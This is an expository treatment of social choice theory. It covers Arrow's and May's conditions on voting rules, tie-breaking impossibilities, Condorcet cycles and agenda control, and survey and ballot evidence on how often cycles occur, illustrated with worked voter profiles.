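# Conditions on Collective Choice and Their Conflict with Majority Voting

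## Preferences, voting rules and the conditions asked of them

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. The group may be an electorate choosing a president, a committee filling a post or a society comparing economic policies. The theory covers all of these because it represents a decision method as a mathematical function from the members' preferences to a collective result. Theorists write down conditions that a fair method should meet, such as equal treatment of voters or respect for a unanimous preference, and work out which methods meet them. The best-known results are proofs that no method can meet all the conditions on certain short lists of mild-sounding ones. Majority voting meets most of the usual conditions but fails a few, and much of the theory grew out of attempts to understand these failures.

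Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet founded the formal study of collective choice in France shortly before the Revolution. Borda proposed in 1781 that voters rank the options and that each option earn points for its place in every ranking. Condorcet, in 1785, preferred to compare the options two at a time by majority vote, and noticed that the majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For more than 150 years afterwards, the people who worked on the problem, including Lewis Carroll, mostly examined particular methods one by one. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, still a graduate student, started instead from conditions and asked which methods meet them. He proved that with three or more options, no method of ranking them meets his whole list. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, then showed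 that for a choice between two options, only majority voting meets a certain short list of conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that respect for unanimous preferences conflicts with minimal liberalism, the condition that at least two people can each decide the collective preference between some pair of options. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved another impossibility result about strategy-proofness, the condition that no voter can ever get a preferred result by reporting a false ranking.

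### Rankings, profiles and two kinds of rule

Voters numbered 1 to n choose from a set X of options. The notation x Rᵢ y means that voter i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that voter i strictly prefers x to y, so x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not. The relation Rᵢ is a ranking, possibly with ties, if it is complete (for any x and y, x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x or both) and transitive (if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z). A profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ lists one ranking for each voter. There are 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

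A ranking records only the order in which a voter prefers the options. Two voters who prefer x to y both rank x above y, even if one has a slight preference and the other a strong one. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His framework therefore excludes methods in which voters grade the options on a scale.

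A social welfare function turns each profile into one collective ranking, R, whose strict part is P. A social choice function turns each profile into a single winning option. An electorate filling one office needs only a winner, but a committee that also wants a reserve candidate in case its first choice declines needs more. A collective ranking with a single option at the top also gives a winner, but knowing only the winner is not enough to recover the ranking.

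### Four rules and one election

Under plurality rule, the option that the most voters rank first wins. The United Kingdom uses this rule to elect members of Parliament, and the United States uses it to elect members of Congress. Under runoff voting, which France uses to elect its president, an option wins if more than half the voters rank it first. If there is no such option, the two with the most first places meet in a second round. The Borda count awards points by position. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero for last place. The option with the highest total wins.

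Pairwise majority rule places x above y when more voters prefer x to y than y to x, and ties them when the numbers are equal. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. There may not be one, since majorities can form a cycle. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

The following profile of 21 voters and four options comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

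| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

Plurality rule elects A, which has eight first places against seven for B and six for C. Eight is not a majority of the 21 voters, so runoff voting holds a second round between A and B. The six voters who ranked C first prefer B to A, so B wins 13 to 8. The Borda count also elects B, whose seven first places at three points each, nine second places at two and five third places at one total 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D.

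Pairwise majority rule gives yet another winner, C, which beats A by 13 to 8, D by 14 to 7 and B by 11 to 10. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, although it is eliminated in the first round of the runoff. The majority ranking is C, B, D, A, so the plurality winner, A, loses every head-to-head contest.

An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives across its head-to-head contests, which for B is 13 + 10 + 21 = 44. B's 21–0 victory over D therefore helps B a great deal, while C's one-vote victory over B hardly helps C. Condorcet instead counted only who won each contest. Theorists still defend both approaches. Voting rules disagree on other profiles too. In an example from the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*, five methods applied to the same 55 ballots produce five different winners.

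### Six conditions

Four plausible rules produce three different winners, and one way to choose between the rules is to look at what each does across all profiles. The six conditions below apply to a social welfare function f, with R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ).

Unrestricted domain is the condition that f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every possible profile, that is, for every list of n rankings of X. The rule "adopt whichever ranking more than half the voters hold" fails this condition. It works in a group that largely agrees, but it gives no result for the 21 voters above, because the largest block has only seven members. Arrow's reason for the condition was that people usually have to choose a rule before they know what everyone's preferences will be.

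Weak Pareto requires a rule to respect unanimity, so if x Pᵢ y for every voter i, then x P y. A rule that always lists the options in alphabetical order violates it, because the result stays the same even when everyone prefers the reverse. Plurality rule also violates it when used to rank all the options, because two options that nobody puts first tie with zero votes, even if every voter prefers one to the other.

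Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the collective ranking of x and y depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Formally, if the profiles ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ and ⟨R₁′, …, Rₙ′⟩ have results R and R′, and Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ order x and y in the same way for every i, then R and R′ must order x and y in the same way. Pairwise majority rule meets this condition because it uses only these comparisons. The Borda count violates it. Suppose that, in the 21-voter election, the six voters who rank C, B, D, A switch to C, D, A, B. No voter's ranking of B against C changes, yet B's score falls from 44 to 32, and C now beats B by 38 to 32. A single voter can have this effect when the scores are close. In a 15-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, one voter who ranks x above z throughout turns a 52–51 Borda lead for z into a 52–51 lead for x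 by rearranging the other options.

Some theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, hold the rankings fixed and remove options: if x wins, x must still win after some losing options drop out. They illustrate a violation with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; 25 per cent rank Kasich, Rubio, Trump. Trump wins under plurality rule because Kasich and Rubio split the vote against him, but either would beat him by 60 to 40 if the other dropped out. The standard modern statement of Arrow's theorem uses the condition on pairs, which holds the options fixed and varies the rankings.

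A voter i is a dictator if i's strict preferences always prevail, that is, if x Pᵢ y implies x P y in every profile and for all x and y. Non-dictatorship requires that no voter be a dictator. The simplest rule that violates this condition copies one named person's ranking. A rule with a dictator can still take the other voters' preferences into account, but only where the dictator is indifferent.

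Anonymity requires f to treat voters equally. If (R₁′, …, Rₙ′) is a reordering of (R₁, …, Rₙ), so that the same rankings are present but different people hold them, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = f(R₁′, …, Rₙ′). A shareholders' meeting with one vote per share breaks this condition whenever the holdings are unequal enough to affect a result.

A voting rule is neutral if it treats all options alike. Let ρ be a renaming of the options, and let ρR be the ranking that places ρ(x) above ρ(y) exactly when R places x above y. The rule f is neutral if f(ρR₁, …, ρRₙ) = ρf(R₁, …, Rₙ) for every ρ, so renaming the options renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else. A two-thirds requirement for amending a constitution violates neutrality because it favours the existing text over its replacement.

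All four rules treat voters alike (anonymity) and options alike (neutrality) until there is a tie. A social choice function must always name one option, so it cannot meet both conditions when there is a tie. Suppose two voters disagree about x and y and the function picks x. If the names of x and y are exchanged, neutrality makes y the winner. But the renamed profile is the old one with the two voters' rankings exchanged, so anonymity makes x the winner. The function therefore has to give up anonymity, for instance through a chairman's casting vote, or neutrality, for instance through a default option. A social welfare function can meet both conditions here because it can rank the options as tied.

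### Anonymity compared with non-dictatorship

With two or more voters and an unrestricted domain, any anonymous rule is non-dictatorial. Suppose an anonymous rule had a dictator, Ann, and that she strictly preferred x to y while another voter, Bob, strictly preferred y to x. The collective ranking would place x above y. If Ann and Bob exchanged rankings, Ann would prefer y to x, so the collective ranking would have to place y above x. But the exchange only reorders the profile, so anonymity requires the same collective ranking as before, which is a contradiction.

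The proof depends on both profiles being possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. He joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so Zelig's strict preferences always prevail and he fits the definition of a dictator, even though majority voting treats the members alike. If Zelig exchanged rankings with the member he outvotes, he would be in a minority of one, which never happens because he always shares his neighbour's preferences.

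Non-dictatorship does not imply anonymity. Suppose four voters choose between x and y, and the first voter has two votes while the others have one each. The first voter is not a dictator, because the other three together can win by 3 to 2. If voters 1 and 2 prefer x and voters 3 and 4 prefer y, x wins by 3 to 2. If voters 1 and 3 then exchange preferences, y wins by 3 to 2. Two voters prefer each option in both cases, so the result depends on who holds which preference, which violates anonymity.

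Dasgupta and Maskin describe non-dictatorship as a weak form of anonymity. Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes only the weaker condition, so it also covers weighted votes and other unequal arrangements, which a theorem assuming anonymity would not.

### Conditions as value judgements

Theorists often call these conditions axioms, which suggests that they are close to self-evident. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and thought they put into general terms the ideas that citizens are sovereign and that choices should be rational. People can weigh value judgments against each other and accept one for elections but reject it for something else, and a proof that several of them conflict does not show which to give up. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, adds that some impossibility is to be expected, because once the conditions rule out every method but one, a further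 condition can rule out that one too. For Sen the real issue is "the reach and reasonableness of the axioms".

Each of the six conditions has critics, or at least awkward cases. Unrestricted domain is stronger than necessary when several people are dividing a pie and each is known to care only about the size of his own slice, because the rule need not handle people who want less. Weak Pareto looks doubtful when unanimity rests on mistakes. Two men may both prefer a duel to no duel, for example, because each overrates his chance of winning. Anonymity gives a person with everything at stake the same say as one with almost nothing at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that, for a choice between two options, votes weighted in proportion to people's stakes produce more total utility than equal votes do. Non-dictatorship is the least disputed, though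 its formal definition can count a harmless follower as a dictator, as in the example of Zelig's committee.

Neutrality seems natural for candidates but much less so for verdicts, where a presumption of innocence deliberately favours one option. It causes more serious trouble when the options are distributions of wealth. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and Paul favours a transfer from Peter to himself, which Peter opposes. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, but their preferences about this transfer were the same, neutrality and IIA would together require the same collective decision on taking from the poor man as on taking from the rich one. Sen calls neutrality a "somewhat flattering name" for a restriction on information.

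IIA is the most disputed of the six. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that it excludes preferences about options that are not irrelevant in any ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln should not have affected whether they collectively preferred Gore to Bush, but their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, were arguably relevant. A voter who ranked Gore, Nader, Bush may well have preferred Gore to Bush more strongly than one who ranked Gore, Bush, Nader. The Borda count gives Gore two points more than Bush on the first ballot and one point more on the second. But voters can rank Nader insincerely to widen that gap. In the 21-voter election, the six supporters of C could have made C the Borda winner by claiming to like B least.

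## Two options: the conditions that single out majority rule

When there are only two options, x and y, there is only one pair to compare, so majorities cannot form a cycle and IIA holds automatically. May's theorem (1952) shows that majority rule is the only way to count the votes that satisfies four conditions.

Let Dᵢ be 1 if voter i prefers x, −1 if voter i prefers y and 0 if voter i is indifferent. A rule f turns the list (D₁, …, Dₙ) into a result, which is 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 for a tie. Under majority rule, x wins when the sum D₁ + … + Dₙ is positive, y wins when it is negative, and the two tie when it is zero.

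Unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality carry over from the general framework. Here f must give exactly one result for every list, and neutrality becomes f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ), so if all the voters reverse their preferences, the result reverses too. The new condition is positive responsiveness. If x wins or ties, and one voter then moves towards x while nobody else changes, x must win outright. A voter moves towards x by giving up a preference for y or by going from indifference to a preference for x.

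May's theorem is that a rule for two options meets all four conditions if and only if it is majority rule.

### A proof with seven voters

Majority rule meets the conditions. It gives a result for every list, the sum does not depend on the order of the voters, and reversing every vote reverses the sign of the sum. If a voter moves towards x, the sum rises, so a sum that was zero or more becomes positive.

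The proof of the converse starts with the case of equal support. Suppose three of seven voters prefer x, three prefer y and one is indifferent, and f makes x the winner. If all seven reverse their preferences, neutrality makes y the winner. But the new list still has three voters for x, three for y and one indifferent, so it is a reordering of the old one and anonymity makes x the winner, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a win for y, so f must give a tie.

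If the indifferent voter now comes to prefer x, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and x wins by 4 to 3. A 5–2 vote can be reached from a tie in which two voters prefer each option and three are indifferent, with the three switching to x one at a time. The first switch makes x the winner, and x remains the winner after the other two. Any majority for x can arise from a tie in this way, and neutrality gives the matching result for y. May wrote the general argument as an induction on the size of the majority.

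This proof uses profiles with indifferent voters, which some ballots do not allow. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give a version that avoids them. Suppose four voters prefer x and three prefer y, but y wins or ties. By neutrality and anonymity, x must win or tie whenever three voters prefer x and four prefer y. But if one voter switches from x to y, the result is such a profile, and positive responsiveness makes y the sole winner, which is a contradiction. Their argument needs positive responsiveness only for voters who switch outright from one option to the other, so a slightly weaker condition is enough.

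### What happens when one condition goes

May also gave, for each condition, a rule that breaks it and meets the other three. Giving one voter two votes violates only anonymity.

A two-thirds rule violates neutrality. Suppose x wins only if it gets more than twice as many votes as y, and y wins otherwise. Then x wins with a 5–2 majority but loses with a 4–3 majority, which would be enough for y. May's theorem is no objection to a deliberate bias, such as the presumption of innocence, because it applies only where nothing favours either option in advance.

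A supermajority rule can also treat the two options alike, for example by declaring a tie unless one of them gets five of the seven votes. Such a rule breaks positive responsiveness. At 3–3 with one voter indifferent, the result is a tie, and it is still a tie after that voter moves to x. May's own example was a rule that gives a tie unless the vote is unanimous. A rule that always picks the option with fewer votes also breaks positive responsiveness, because gaining a vote can make an option lose.

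May's example of a rule that violates unrestricted domain follows the majority but gives both results at once when the votes are equal. The conditions are also independent in a stronger sense. May showed in 1953 that however one divides the four into two groups, some rule meets one group and not the other, as Gammie recounts in *May's Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the proof.

Positive responsiveness is probably the hardest of the four to defend as a matter of fairness. A committee might reasonably prefer deadlock to a decision by one vote, and a symmetrical supermajority rule favours neither a person nor an option. A natural weakening, monotonicity, requires only that extra support never harm an option, and symmetrical supermajority rules meet it. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, show that majority rule still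 stands out among the anonymous, neutral and monotonic rules for two options, because it leaves the fewest ties. Whenever any other rule of this kind names a single winner, majority rule names the same one. So the case for majority rule over its symmetrical rivals is that it reaches a decision more often. (With three or more options, high thresholds have a further use, since they can prevent cycles.)

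### Honest voting

Majority rule between two options also gives nobody a reason to vote falsely. If a voter prefers x, voting for x instead of abstaining or voting for y raises the sum. This can change a win for y into a tie, or a tie into a win for x, but never the reverse. A voter who thinks a tie is better than losing and worse than winning therefore does at least as well by voting honestly, however the others vote. An indifferent voter gains nothing by voting falsely.

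Many other rules have this property, as long as extra support never harms an option. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, start from the known result that when every voter has a strict preference and the rule always names one winner, the anonymous and strategy-proof rules are exactly the quota rules. Under a quota rule, x wins if at least k voters choose it, and y wins otherwise. With seven voters there are nine quota rules, from k = 0, under which x always wins, to k = 8, under which y always wins.

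Adding neutrality leaves at most one rule. If x needs k votes to win, y needs n + 1 − k, and neutrality requires these numbers to be equal, so k = (n + 1)/2. With seven voters, k is four, which is majority rule. Strategy-proofness can therefore replace positive responsiveness in singling out majority rule, but only when the number of voters is odd, because otherwise k is not a whole number.

If voters can be indifferent, too few may take sides for a quota to settle the result. Basile and colleagues prove that every anonymous, strategy-proof rule then consists of a series of quotas, each applied only if the earlier ones have not settled the result. In one of their examples with eleven voters, a change to the status quo passes if at least five people want it, or if two, three or four want it and fewer than seven oppose it. With n voters there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ such rules, or 256 for seven voters. None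 of them is neutral, because when everyone is indifferent the rule must still pick x or y, and swapping x and y leaves the profile unchanged.

### Ties and the demand for one winner

May's rules can declare a tie, but an office usually needs one holder. When two voters disagree, as in the earlier example, no rule can choose exactly one winner while treating both voters alike and both options alike. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, calls this the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (always choosing one winner).

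The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose that renaming the options produces the same ballots, cast by different voters. Anonymity then requires the same winner, while neutrality requires the winner to be renamed with the other options. Only an option that keeps its name can satisfy both conditions. When two voters disagree about x and y, exchanging the names changes both options, so neither can win. The same is true of three voters who rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, since renaming x as y, y as z and z as x changes every option's name but produces the same three ballots.

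The economist Hervé Moulin worked out when such profiles exist for n voters with strict rankings of m options. As Xia reports his result, an anonymous and neutral rule that always names one winner is impossible exactly when m is a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1, with repeats allowed. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, and every whole number from 2 upwards is a sum of twos and threes, so six voters cannot have such a rule for two or more options. With seven voters, the rule is impossible only when the number of options is a multiple of 7.

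When such a sum exists, the options can be divided into groups of the sizes in the sum, and the renaming can move each option one place round its group. Applying the renaming repeatedly to any ranking eventually returns the original ranking. The number of different ballots along the way is the least common multiple of the group sizes. This number divides n, so the voters can split equally among these ballots. The renaming then gives back the same ballots but moves every option, so no option can win.

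For the converse, *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) puts options in the same class if the profile's symmetries can exchange them. The size of each class divides n. If m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, some class must contain a single option, and a rule can elect that option.

That option may be a terrible choice. Suppose 21 voters rank four options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
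|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C | D |
| 7 | B | C | A | D |
| 7 | C | A | B | D |

With 21 voters and four options, there is an anonymous and neutral rule that always picks one winner, because 4 is not a sum of 3s, 7s and 21s, the divisors of 21 greater than 1. But suppose all 21 voters rank D last, and renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the same number of each ballot. D is the only option that keeps its name, so every such rule must elect D.

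A natural further requirement is Pareto, under which an option cannot win if everyone prefers a particular other option to it. Moulin's condition then becomes stricter. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, give it as gcd(n, m!) = 1, which means that no whole number from 2 to m divides n. If such a number d does divide n, the voters can rank d options in a cycle, as in the table, and all place the other options below them, so Pareto rules out every option outside the cycle. If no such number divides n, no profile has this kind of symmetry and the problem does not arise. With two options, both of Moulin's conditions reduce to an odd number of voters. With 21 voters and four options, only the condition without Pareto is met. With seven voters, a fair rule can respect Pareto for up to six options.

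Most groups accept a small unfairness instead, such as a casting vote or a default option. Xia shows that any anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties has a tie-breaking method that keeps both conditions on every profile where that is possible, and that a computer can apply such a method efficiently for full rankings.

The obstacle also arises outside voting. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a similar result that covers chess tournaments and sports leagues. If two tied players have symmetrical records, an even-handed rule must either leave them tied or use something outside the records, such as a coin flip.

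### Extending the theorem to three or more options

May thought his result covered larger sets of options, because a group's choice could be built from its choices between pairs. Arrow objected that this works only if the collective preferences are transitive. If a group picks x over y, y over z and z over x, these choices do not determine what it should pick from all three. Arrow also pointed out that with more than two options, many rules meet May's conditions, including plurality rule and the Borda count.

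One way to extend the theorem beyond two options is to decide between each pair separately. Sen did this with a form of neutrality strong enough to imply independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Gammie checked Sen's version by computer. The conditions then single out pairwise majority rule for any number of options, but the collective preference need not be transitive.

Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, instead let each voter name one option or abstain, and show that the natural versions of May's four conditions then single out plurality rule. The proof is close to May's. If an option won or tied with fewer votes than another, swapping the two options' names would give it more votes without making it the sole winner, which violates positive responsiveness. Goodin and List defend plurality rule only where ballots collect a single vote, and do not defend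 the use of such ballots.

Horan and colleagues object that first choices alone often give too little information to identify a collective preference. They use an example from the mathematician Peter Fishburn in which, of 100 voters, 34 rank x, y, z, 33 rank y, z, x, and 33 rank z, y, x. Plurality elects x with 34 votes, although the other 66 voters rank x last and y would beat either rival head to head.

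Goodin and List show that when voters can mark every option they approve of, the conditions instead single out approval voting, which elects the option with the most marks. This result requires anonymity to apply to each option's marks separately, because ordinary anonymity would also allow a rule that gives half a vote to each option on a ballot with two marks.

With full rankings, May's conditions alone allow too many rules. Horan and colleagues give an example with seven voters, also from Fishburn. Three rank y, x, z, two rank x, z, y, one ranks x, y, z and one ranks z, y, x. Every scoring rule that awards more points for each higher place elects x, but if z drops out, y beats x by 4 to 3.

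To exclude such reversals they add Nash independence, which requires the set of winners to stay the same when losing options drop out. They also adapt positive responsiveness. If a winning or tied option x rises past y on one ballot, x must remain among the winners, y must not be among them, and no new option may join them. On profiles of strict rankings that have a Condorcet winner, the only rule that meets all these conditions is the one that elects it. (If the number of voters is even, positive responsiveness must also cover several voters moving at once.)

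Meeting these conditions requires giving up the unrestricted domain. Suppose that two of four voters rank the options x, y, z, one ranks them y, z, x, and one ranks them z, x, y. Option x beats y by 3 to 1, y beats z by 3 to 1, and x and z tie, so no option beats both its rivals.

- No option can win alone on a profile without a Condorcet winner. Some rival at least ties with it, so if the third option dropped out, May's theorem would put that rival among the winners, against Nash independence.
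- Option z cannot be among the winners. If it were, one of the voters who rank x, y, z could move z to the top, and positive responsiveness would make z the sole winner. But z would then only tie with y, and no option can win alone without beating both others.
- That leaves x and y tied. If z drops out they must still tie, but x beats y by 3 to 1.

So no rule meets the conditions, although x would become the Condorcet winner if a single voter moved it to the top. The impossibility therefore arises just one voter's change away from the profiles where the theorem works. It holds for strict rankings with at least three voters and three options, except when there are exactly three of each. In that case, a rule that declares all three options tied when they form a cycle meets every condition. Dasgupta and Maskin single out majority rule in a different way, as the rule that meets a list of conditions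 on the widest range of profiles.

Holliday and Pacuit keep the full range of profiles for three options and do without Nash independence. Their conditions lead to minimax voting, which looks at each option's heaviest head-to-head defeat and elects the option whose heaviest defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats and so always wins. To May's conditions they add four more:

- Positive involvement: an extra voter who ranks a winning option first cannot make it lose.
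- Near immunity to spoilers: if a would win alone without b, and a beats b head to head, then b's entry cannot make a lose unless b itself wins.
- Homogeneity: doubling every ballot costs no winner its place.
- Block preservation: adding one voter with each possible ranking costs no winner its place.

Together with May's conditions, these imply that any Condorcet winner must win. When there is a cycle, the winner depends mainly on positive involvement. Suppose four voters rank x, y, z, three rank y, z, x and two rank z, x, y. Then x beats y by a margin of 3, y beats z by 5 and z beats x by 1, so minimax elects x.

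If z won, positive involvement would require z to keep winning after we added four voters who rank z, y, x. But y would then beat both x and z by one vote and so would have to win alone. If y won, it would have to keep winning after we added two voters who rank y, x, z, but x would then be the Condorcet winner and would have to win alone. This leaves x as the only possible winner. When the sizes of the defeats run the other way round the cycle, this argument does not eliminate every rival, and the proof also needs positive responsiveness, homogeneity and block preservation.

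The result covers elections with three options and does not settle how to break ties between minimax winners. It also depends on how much weight one gives to near immunity to spoilers, the only condition on the list that the Borda count fails.

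## Three or more options: majority cycles and how often they occur

With a third option, the majorities on different pairs can contradict one another. Condorcet's example needs only three voters.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, even though every voter's own ranking is transitive. The cycle arises because each majority is a different pair of voters. Only voter 1 is in both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C, and one vote is not enough for A to beat C.

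Pairwise majority rule meets weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship. As Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, point out, what it fails is unrestricted domain, because a cycle is not a ranking and the rule therefore has no valid result for this profile. (Arrow's theorem shows that every rule meeting the other three conditions has the same trouble.)

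Longer cycles can produce larger majorities against every option. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, give an example in which six voters rank six options in the same circular order, each starting one place further round than the last. Whichever option wins, five of the six voters prefer the one just before it in the circle. With 100 voters and 100 options arranged the same way, 99 voters prefer the one just before the winner.

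### Who sets the order of votes

Committees often choose among several options by a series of majority votes, in which the winner of each vote is paired against the next option. If the three voters above vote honestly, the result depends entirely on the order in which the options are voted on.

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
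| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The option that enters last wins, so a chair who wants B puts A against C first. This plan can fail if voters look ahead. Suppose A meets B first and the winner meets C. A would lose to C and B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B. Voter 1 likes A best but prefers B to C, and so votes for B, which wins. The chair can still obtain any of the three results by choosing a different order. When there is a Condorcet winner, the chair has no such power over honest voters, because that option wins every vote it takes part in.

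A series of majority votes can even end with an option that every voter ranks below another option. If a fourth option, D, is directly below C in each ranking, the voters rank A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. All three prefer C to D. But if the first vote is between B and C, B wins, then loses to A, and A loses to D by 2 to 1.

### How far the cycles can go

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that for any choice of winner in each pair of options, some set of voter rankings produces exactly those majority results.

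The proof builds the profile two voters at a time. To make x beat y, it adds one voter who ranks x first, y second and the other options below them in some order, and another who ranks the other options in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Doing this for every pair takes m(m − 1) voters for m options, or twelve voters for four options. For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives six voters, two with each ranking in Condorcet's example. The theorem means that any pattern of majorities can arise from voters who each have a ranking, so a guarantee against cycles has to come from which rankings the voters hold.

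Richard McKelvey's result from the 1970s concerns policies that vary in several dimensions. Suppose three councillors set budgets for schools and roads, so that a policy is a point on a plane, and each prefers policies closer to her ideal point. If the three ideal points lie on a line, the middle one beats every other policy, which is a case of single-peaked preferences. If they form a triangle, every policy loses to some other. No policy lies on all three sides of the triangle, so for any policy there are two councillors whose ideal points are joined by a side it is not on. Some other policy is closer to both of their ideal points, and they vote for it.

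A chair can use this to lead the council almost anywhere. Reflecting a policy across the line through two councillors' ideal points leaves both exactly as far from it as before. If the move stops just short of the mirror image, both are slightly better off and vote for it. Suppose the three ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the policy starts at its centre, and each pair of councillors approves one such move in turn. After three votes the policy is roughly 2, 2.6 and 3.6 times as far from the three ideal points as it was at the start, so all three councillors are worse off. Further rounds can take it as far away as the chair likes. From there the councillors will unanimously accept any policy near the middle, so the chair can propose whichever of these they prefer.

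McKelvey proved in general that if there is no Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. With several dimensions, a Condorcet winner normally requires the voters' ideal points to balance around it in every direction, a condition that Charles Plott identified in 1967. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, call this condition highly unlikely in large national elections. To steer the outcome this way, the chair must know everyone's preferences, be free to propose any point and hold as many votes as the route requires.

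### The chance of a cycle when rankings are random

Estimates of how often cycles occur usually start from a model in which each voter is equally likely to hold any strict ranking, independently of the others. With three voters and three options, this gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle arises only if the voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse set, ACB, BAC and CBA. There are six ways to assign each set to the three voters, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 1 in 18, are cyclic.

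With three options, a very large number of voters and all rankings equally likely, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is about 8.8 per cent. Option A beats B half the time and C half the time. These victories tend to go together, because a voter who ranks A above B has a two-thirds chance of also ranking A above C. The chance that A beats both is therefore 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent it would be if the victories were independent. Adding the equal chances for B and C gives a 91.2 per cent chance of a Condorcet winner. The chance that there is none grows with the number of options, to about 25 per cent for five, 37 per cent for seven and nearly half for ten.

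These figures depend heavily on the assumption that opinion is perfectly balanced. With a million voters, the typical margin between two options in this model is less than a thousand votes, so every contest is close to a tie and chance decides the results. Real electorates lean one way or the other. If 51 per cent of a population prefers A to B, a million voters drawn from it give A a lead of about 20,000, which chance will hardly ever reverse. The figures are also not an upper limit on how often cycles occur, since a population split equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's example would have a cycle with margins of 2 to 1 at any size.

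Barbaro and Kurella tested the assumption on surveys of voters from 59 countries. For 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates, they could reject the hypothesis that voters were equally likely to place that party or candidate anywhere in the ranking. Voters also rated parties lower the further away they perceived them to be on a left–right scale. This matters for cycles because a cycle of three options requires each to be some voters' least favourite, and voters seldom like a party least when it stands between the other two on such a scale.

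### Counts from surveys and ballots

Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey covered 265 elections, of which 25, or 9.4 per cent, had cycles. That rate is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish it. The figure also combines electorates of very different kinds and sizes, and Van Deemen thought the frequency of cycles was far from settled. Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections in the earlier literature with a likely cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American one of 2016.

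Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 national elections between 1996 and 2021, 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential, with about 1,730 respondents in each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles lower down the order were also rare, and of more than 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle.

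Narrow margins did not change this. In the Dutch survey of 2017, which had 938 respondents, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only about 5 per cent of respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, the ranking that favours both reversals. Most other respondents had rankings that worked against at least one of them.

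Preference orders inferred from surveys depend on how people use the rating scale, and equal ratings count as indifference. Ranked ballots record the order directly. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how many elections in three large collections had a Condorcet winner.

| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 |
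| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 |
| Australia, state and mayoral | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

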